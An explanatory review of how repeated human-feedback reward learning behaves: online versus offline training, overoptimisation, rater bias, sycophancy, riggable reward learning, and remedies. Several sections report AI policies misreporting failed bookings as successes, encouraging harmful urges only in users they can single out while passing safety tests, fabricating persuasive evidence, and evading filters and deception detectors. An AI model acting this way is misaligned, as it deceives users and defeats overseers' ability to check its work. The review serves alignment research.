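|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | All so far; the latest round only; an equal sample from each round |
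| Reward used to train the policy | The latest model; the average of all models' scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting point of the policy | The original model; the previous round's final policy; a blend |

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but using only the latest 1,000 also gave much better results than the first round. That setup had the same number of comparisons, starting policy and training procedure as round one, but its reward model learned from a later policy's responses. This is the study's best evidence that fresh comparisons help even when the total number stays the same. However, this configuration had only four seeds because the team ran short of computing time.

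Sampling equally from each round, with the total held at 1,000, did slightly better than using only the latest round. Ensuring that no instruction appeared twice in the sample made little difference.

The fourth round's reward model may have used only 1,000 comparisons, but reaching that round took 4,000. Wolf and colleagues didn't report results for a one-shot reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses, which a developer limited to a fixed number of comparisons would need. Asghari and colleagues tested a much larger policy and found that, at equal numbers of comparisons, their periodic procedure achieved clearly higher win rates than one-shot learning. Since each study covers the other's main gap, the benefit of fresh comparisons looks real, at least with a simulated human.

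### Old reward models and old policies

Fitting a reward model to a growing dataset takes longer every round. Combining the reward models from earlier rounds would avoid this. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of the combinations clearly beat using the latest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as keeping all the data.

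In McKinney's grid world, averaging five reward models, each fitted to a sample of the same comparisons, kept relearned policies from failing. Wolf's experiment averaged models from different rounds. The older models had not been trained on recent responses, so averaging could bring back errors that a later round had corrected.

The policy's starting point mattered more. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. Policies that continued this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold scores stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that used the same sampling of old and new comparisons but restarted each time improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy produces much the same responses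 each time, so a better reward has few alternatives to reinforce.

The blend set the new policy's weights between the previous round's starting and final weights, so the policy kept some of what it had gained. On average, performance improved steadily, and a larger reward model helped considerably. But the blend couldn't recover seeds that had already overoptimised badly.

Correcting the reward doesn't necessarily correct the policy. Someone who continues training the same model needs to stop each round before further training harms the policy, which is hard to judge without a gold reward. Restarting each round avoids this problem, but Wolf and colleagues note that it limits how far the policy can improve.

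### Each restart is a relearning test

Restarting also tests the reward on a new policy. In the fourth round, for example, a policy that has never trained on a learned reward starts from the original model and trains on a frozen reward that the team fitted to other policies' responses. This is essentially the relearning test that exposed bad rewards on Atari and in HalfCheetah. Here the results got better from round to round, so the reward itself improved, not just one policy that trained alongside it.

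The test is milder than the one in HalfCheetah, though, because the language model already writes reasonably well at the start. It also has the same architecture and starting weights as the policies that supplied the comparisons, so it will probably find many of the same exploits. A larger model, or one from a different family, might find others, but Wolf and colleagues didn't train either kind on their final rewards.

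The restarts may also help explain why keeping old comparisons worked so well. A restarted policy produces responses like those from earlier rounds before it produces new ones, and a reward model fitted only to the latest responses has little data about the earlier kind.

### Fresh responses without fresh answers

Many other studies report that "online" training of language models beats "offline" training, but they often use "online" to mean something other than repeated reward learning. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), the term does match repeated reward learning, because the learner can ask for more preferences during training. In much of the literature, as in the Rufus-Air recipe, an online learner only writes new responses, and a fixed reward model scores them.

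The best-known study of the second kind is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind. (This is a different group from the one that proved the bound on a reward model's error.) The study tested two ways of training a policy from the same comparisons. The offline version trained the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss similar to DPO's. The online version first fitted a preference model to the comparisons, to predict which of two responses wins. Throughout training, the policy then wrote new pairs of responses, the preference model picked the winners, and the policy trained on these labelled pairs with the same loss.

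An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and judged the results. Both versions eventually overoptimised on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. But the online version reached a higher peak and generally won more often at a given KL divergence.

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations. One was that the online version saw a wider range of responses. They saved every response pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This policy did little better than the ordinary offline policy, except on the chat dataset. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the order made the difference. A little shuffling did no harm, which means that the responses need to come from a recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the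 latest one.

Another explanation for the gap was that the offline data contained poor responses. The team took pairs from a fully trained online policy, labelled them with the gold model and trained an offline policy on them. That policy barely improved on its starting point, even though these responses were much better. The starting policy would hardly ever have written them, and pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. Switching to a loss that just imitates the winning response narrowed the gap on some datasets but not on others. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, did not close it.

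The remaining explanation concerned the separate preference model, which picked the winning response more accurately than the offline policy did when used as a classifier. But offline policies that classified more accurately did not write noticeably better responses, so Tang and colleagues doubted that accuracy alone could explain the gap. They concluded that training on the current policy's own responses is fundamental.

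As the online policy moved away from its starting point, the fixed preference model became less accurate on the new responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the overoptimisation. A further round would have supplied new answers about those responses, which the fixed model lacked.

### Is the separate reward model the real cause?

Tang's online version had a separate preference model as well as fresh responses, and the other version had neither. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that the preference model matters more than the fresh responses. They start from a result in information theory. If a model fitted to a set of comparisons labels new responses, the new labels can't contain any information about people that wasn't in the original comparisons.

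Swamy and colleagues also prove that training a policy directly on comparisons and training it through a reward model produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards and training finds the best solution in both cases. In practice, the resulting policies differ. Their experiments with summaries of Reddit posts used the same comparisons, starting model, training method and settings for both. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the online version's summaries to those from direct training. Online training even improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human data.

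Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a learner can learn the reward just from examples in which reaching the exit beats not reaching it, but to learn the policy directly it needs evidence about the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions more easily, a reward model will generalise better than a policy trained directly on the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then use the reward to find the directions. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra responses simply make training easier.

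In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) try to measure how much the separate preference model contributes. They call it a key factor but accept that fresh responses probably contribute too. Their method trains the policy offline but replaces the yes-or-no labels with a mixture of those labels and the preference model's probabilities. Suppose a person chose response A and the preference model gives A a 60% chance of winning. Ordinary DPO pushes the policy's prediction towards 100%. An equal mixture pushes it towards 80%, so a near-tie has less effect than a clear win.

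A gold reward judged policies with 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison with fresh responses ran for three rounds, with one fixed preference model throughout. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment after randomly reversing some of the original labels. The table gives average win rates in percent:

| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
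| DPO with the preference model's probabilities | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Three rounds of fresh responses | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With the original labels, adding the preference model's probabilities closed half of the gap between ordinary DPO and the three rounds. Measured by average gain in gold reward, it closed only about a third. So the separate model carries useful information that ordinary DPO doesn't extract, but much of the three rounds' advantage remains unexplained.

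The last column shows the risk of repeating rounds without new human answers. With 45% of the labels reversed, even an obvious preference is labeled correctly only 55% of the time, and the preference model learns very little. Each round of new responses then made the policy worse, with win rates of 19%, 13% and 11%, and it finished well below its starting point. The offline policies declined much less. A policy that keeps producing new responses for a bad reward model has more opportunities to exploit its errors.

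### When the one-shot version has a reward model too

If a separate reward model fully explained the gap, giving one to the one-shot version would remove it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In both versions, the same public reward model ranked the responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. The model generated all its responses before training in the offline version and generated new ones at every step in the online version.

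The gap remained large on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. With one GPT-4 judge, the length-corrected win rate was 53% for the offline policy and 83% for the online policy. With another, the rates were 39% and 63%. Letting the policy that wrote the responses lag up to ten steps behind gave almost the same results as updating it at every step, which fits Tang's finding about mild shuffling.

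The team also trained models on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer against the correct one. This training uses no reward model, so differences in reward model accuracy can't affect the results. Offline training raised the score on a standard set of problems from 47% to 54%, and online training raised it to 59%. Fresh responses therefore help even when the scoring is essentially right.

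The everyday instructions came from only 1,000 prompts, and 32 training steps covered all of them. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, so the offline version could go over the same pairs nearly 50 times, while the online version got new pairs on each pass. This repetition may explain some of the offline version's disadvantage. The fixed reward model also favoured long answers, and the online policies' answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length when they chose which version of each policy to keep. In repeated reward learning, people could have marked the padded answers down.

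These experiments show why a policy should train on its own current responses, but not why going back to the human helps, because none of them included that step. Wolf's experiment separates the two effects. In every round, including the first, the policy trained on its own fresh responses, and a separate reward model scored them, so neither factor can explain why later rounds did better than the first. The set of human comparisons used to learn the reward did change between rounds.

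The same reasoning applies to Asghari's one-shot procedure, which also had a reward model and trained the policy on its current responses, yet it got the worst results. The team also tried an online procedure with no reward model, in which the policy learned directly from new answers about its latest responses. This did somewhat better than the one-shot procedure but much worse than the online procedure with a reward model. Training therefore benefits from having both new answers and a separate reward model.

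Swamy's information argument supports the same conclusion, because a new answer from a person can add information about what people want and a fixed reward model can't. The dispute over why online methods do better is therefore mostly about how to get the most out of a given set of comparisons. Repeated reward learning has an additional advantage because it keeps adding comparisons of the kinds of outputs the policy is starting to produce.

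### Rounds with real people

Wolf's and Asghari's experiments both used a model in place of the human labeller. Such a labeller doesn't tire, and it has a single, fixed set of preferences. Swamy and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model isn't a reasonable assumption when the data combines many raters, as large datasets have to. The gold reward's score also counts as the truth, so the experiments can't show whether a persuasive but wrong response misled anyone. Zhang imitated carelessness by reversing labels at random, but real raters may all make the same mistake.

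The most direct evidence with real people is still a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds to models trained on the original, static comparisons. This could be an effect of having more data, so the team also trained two policies using reward models trained on equally large datasets. One dataset contained only original comparisons. The other mixed original comparisons with comparisons of responses picked by an earlier reward model and of responses from the repeatedly updated policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy from the mixed dataset. This agrees with Wolf's result for the latest 1,000 comparisons, and here people both supplied the answers and judged the outcome. But it is one experiment about helpfulness in conversation, and it doesn't separate the benefit of the updated policies from that of the responses the reward model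 picked.

In the same year, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described two rounds with an agent that follows spoken or written requests in a simulated world. People asked it to build various towers, and the first round collected 55,000 of these episodes. The researchers fitted a reward model to human feedback on the episodes and used it to train a new agent. They then let people interact with that agent, added the new feedback to the old and trained a second agent. They present this as a proof of concept and leave open how the results depend on the amount of feedback and how best to alternate between training and interaction.

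The Meta chat models that Nie and colleagues described in 2026 are the fullest recent example of repeating the rounds, but the public trials did not include a matching model whose reward had stayed fixed since the first round. It is still uncertain how much a chat model in 2025 or 2026 benefits from asking real people again, with everything else held equal.

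## What if the human's answers are mistaken, or shaped by the policy?

The simulated labellers in most of these experiments made either no mistakes or random ones. Random mistakes matter less as answers accumulate, but real people also make systematic mistakes, which further rounds don't remove.

Suppose a chatbot can give either a hesitant, correct answer or a confident, wrong one. The raters can't check the facts, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the confident answer. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts that answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, no matter how much better the hesitant one is. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of this gap is about 0.20, and there is still a 2% chance that most raters happened to pick the correct answer. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and that chance is practically zero, so the extra comparisons have only increased the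 learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

When the chatbot is trained on that ranking, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the odds of the confident answer rise by a factor of 1.5, and the new policy gives it 60% of the time. With the same reference in every round, the share stays at 60%. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 every round, and after ten rounds the chatbot gives the confident wrong answer 98% of the time.

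People can rank answers lower when a policy has padded them to score well on the reward model. But if the policy sounds more and more certain and people also prefer that, each new batch of comparisons reinforces the reward model's error.

A well-known error of this kind is *sycophancy*, agreeing with a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a bias in people's preferences can carry over into the reward even with unlimited data. Training on that reward increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the starting policy's agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than its correcting ones.

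Training can make agreeing responses more common even when they score worse on average. Suppose one response corrects the user and ten agree, and the starting policy corrects half the time. People prefer each of nine agreeing responses to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Each of the nine scores 0.41 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.6 below it, so the agreeing responses are slightly worse on average. Very light training (β = 20) slightly lowers their share. With β = 1, however, the policy almost never gives the absurd response and gives the other nine more often, so the share of agreeing responses rises from 50% to 57%.

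To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of responses to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. Preference training therefore pushes towards the truth on most of these questions but away from it on a large minority.

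### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A learner can also infer the wrong reward if it misunderstands how people's choices relate to what they want. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine how far a person's behaviour can depart from the learner's assumptions before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, even with unlimited demonstrations.

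If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, it has been proved that no departure from optimal behavior is safe. A more forgiving learner assumes that people choose according to Jeon's formula for noisy choices, applied to the long-run value of each action. This learner still finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But it ranks all the other policies correctly only if its sole mistake is about how random the person is.

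In the house example, suppose the garden is worth 2, the kitchen 1 and the study 0. Out of habit, the person goes to the garden 50% of the time, the study 30% and the kitchen 20%. The learner correctly ranks the garden first but wrongly ranks the study above the kitchen. A robot with this reward behaves well while the garden is open, but if somebody locks it, the robot goes to the study instead of the kitchen. In the confident chatbot example, even the weaker guarantee fails, because people choose the worse answer more often than the better one.

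None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of where actions lead. Suppose a person takes a reward of 1 now instead of 1.5 one step later, because they discount each step by half. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is worth at most 1.11.

These theorems require exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right ranking, so they don't show how far off the reward will be when the model is slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. Comparisons of finished rollouts should avoid part of this problem, because the person sees what happened and doesn't have to plan, but they still require people to prefer the better rollout more often than not.

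### Steering what the reward becomes

A policy can also affect the answers people give. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward while it acts and tries to score well on whichever reward it ends up with.

In one example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as their goal. The mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child can score 10 on the banker's reward but only 1 on the doctor's. A child who wants the highest final score therefore asks the mother. The child learns nothing about which career is right, because they already knew what each parent would say and chose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

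Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward it will learn on average. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions may reveal but can't alter. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed and the child only had to find out their view. A process can also be neither riggable nor uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the child can't rig the outcome, because the chance of each career is the same whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask still decides the career.

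Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under both the banker's reward and the doctor's reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the possible rewards would lead the agent to make one.

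An agent may also avoid learning from people. In a small grid version of the example, both parents would answer "doctor", and an agent that hasn't asked them gives the banker and doctor rewards equal weight. The agent avoided its parents and took the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 points under that equal weighting. Under the doctor reward, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9.

These results apply to an agent that knows how its reward will be learned and plans for the reward it will have at the end. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. People are meant to modify repeated reward learning as it runs, so the remaining question is whether its policies would rig it.

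### Does influence require planning?

In the usual loop, developers freeze the reward model while the policy trains. A response earns no extra reward in the current round for changing people's answers in the next, so training gives the policy no incentive to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier work that makes a similar argument, that a system has no incentive to change a person's reward if its objective ignores such changes.

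This is a good reply to the worry about an agent like the child, which looks ahead to its final reward, but it doesn't deal with influence that is rewarded immediately. Suppose that when a booking assistant's tool fails, the assistant claims 1% of the time that the booking went through. Users can't see the failure, and they give a thumbs-up to 90% of the false claims and 30% of the honest reports. If each round trains the assistant to reproduce the responses that got a thumbs-up, the odds of a false claim triple every time. After five rounds, the assistant makes the false claim in 71% of failures, even though each round used only the current ratings.

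Shortening the planning horizon can even make things worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that offers clickbait, which attracts users at first but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that counts only the next click always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the lost trust and doesn't.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this kind of selection over repeated rounds of training. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the policy talked to these users and was then trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The next round used the updated policy.

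Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the policy learned to hide errors and claim success. In a therapy task, where users described urges such as drug use, it learned to encourage those urges. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the policy could not carry out a long plan. Optimising over as many as ten steps made training unstable and did not significantly increase harm.

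In one experiment with the therapy policy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The policy learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

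The researchers designed the simulated users to give harmful replies good ratings, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a policy can learn to target such users even when they are a small minority. Paid annotators are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about them, but Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as Bai's crowdworkers did.

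### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real evaluators. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. In the question task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after reward training, without being told which were which, and were paid more for correct judgements.

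Training barely improved correctness, but the evaluators approved more of the outputs and made more errors:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
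| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, 558 seconds instead of 540, so carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors. Wen and colleagues trained on each reward only once. If they had used their evaluators' verdicts as data for another round, about two thirds of the wrong answers in the question task would have counted as right.

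A later re-examination weakens the study considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the study's code that the reward models for the question task never received the story. The policy received only its beginning, which didn't contain enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward models could reward arguments only for sounding good.

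Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but switched to Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. Accuracy also no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned to do little better than guess, though its accuracy didn't fall.

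The rerun covered only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. The original finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands for the models that Wen's group trained. It is now evidence that training favours persuasion when neither the policy nor the judge can work out the truth, but much weaker evidence about training in which they can. About a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off, and nobody has reported a corrected run.

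### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a deployed system involved user ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this reward, combined with other changes, such as those to memory and training data, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Both are early assessments by the developer, without measurements, and nobody outside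 the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the usual automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. This matters for repeated learning because user approval helped to train the model and then helped to select it for release, so the same bias entered twice. The problem became clear over the two days after the release, as staff monitored early usage, other internal signals and user feedback.

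### When people change

Some changes in people's answers come from learning rather than error. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives small examples in which watching someone learn reveals more about their preferences than watching an expert.

Suppose a person can press either of two buttons, and each gives an apple half the time and a banana the other half. An experienced person has no reason to favour one button, so their choices reveal nothing about their tastes. A beginner doesn't know the odds. After getting an apple, they press the same button again if they like apples or the other one if they don't, so their second choice reveals their preference.

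In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, a learning demonstrator was also more informative than an experienced one when both acted quite randomly, but less informative when both acted more precisely. The reward learner must assume the right kind of demonstrator, though. When it treated a learning demonstrator as experienced, the probability it gave to the true reward hardly rose above the initial 4%. Mistakes about exactly how the person learned did much less harm. Giles and Chan take this as support for letting people practise before collecting their data, as Christiano's Atari raters did.

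Learning which button gives which fruit doesn't change whether someone likes apples. The problem is harder when the system changes what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. He would rate the first one −100 by his current standards and each later one 100 by his new standards. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up his ratings over three steps gains 100 by converting him. Bob would object to this before his conversion but approve of it afterward.

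Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count. Relying on the person's initial preferences can lock them in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his reward, it will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Asking him again may not help, because he may confirm his current preference each time. Judging everything by his final preferences leaves the system free to change them, and Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary RLHF, where people judge a response after reading it.

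A more cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, this rule permits only doing nothing. It could also rule out useful influence, since teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. All eight rules either allow influence that people may not want or can be too cautious to be useful. The mathematics alone can't identify the right rule, because the same numbers could represent Bob falling for a conspiracy theory or coming to enjoy something worthwhile.

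If the policy has changed the person, the choice of which answers to keep also determines which of their preferences the reward reflects. Fitting the reward to all the answers mixes the person's earlier and later preferences, while dropping the old answers leaves only the later ones.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Williams and colleagues tried to counter harmful ratings by mixing standard safety data into each round, up to 75% of the training data, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The models did score better on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

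Another safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version tested was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed.

Another approach tries to detect deception from a model's internal activity. One such detector had scored 99.3% at identifying a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When Wen and colleagues applied an improved version to their own programming model, it did little better than guessing.

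If developers know the direction of a bias, they can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with two answers and β = 1, a penalty of 0.41 on the confident wrong answer cancels its advantage, and the policy goes back to giving that answer half the time. They haven't tested this minimal penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy. Both penalties need a program that detects agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against that program may learn to exploit its mistakes.

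Armstrong and colleagues remove the incentive to steer the answers by having the agent maximise the reward people would have given it if it had followed some fixed default policy, rather than the reward they will eventually give it. In the grid where both parents say doctor, this agent went straight for the doctor's reward and earned 0.9. Outside a grid, somebody would have to work out what people would have said if the agent had behaved differently.

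The remaining option is to help the judge see what is true. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness gave more correct answers, and that their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Chandna and colleagues also raised accuracy by restoring the full story, but they restored it for both the policy and the reward model, so better judging alone doesn't explain the gain.

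Wen and colleagues suggest that other language models could help human evaluators by criticising an answer, debating it, writing tests for a program or breaking a task into smaller parts. They didn't try any of these with their own evaluators, and they note that most earlier studies of such help didn't test it on errors that are hard to spot.
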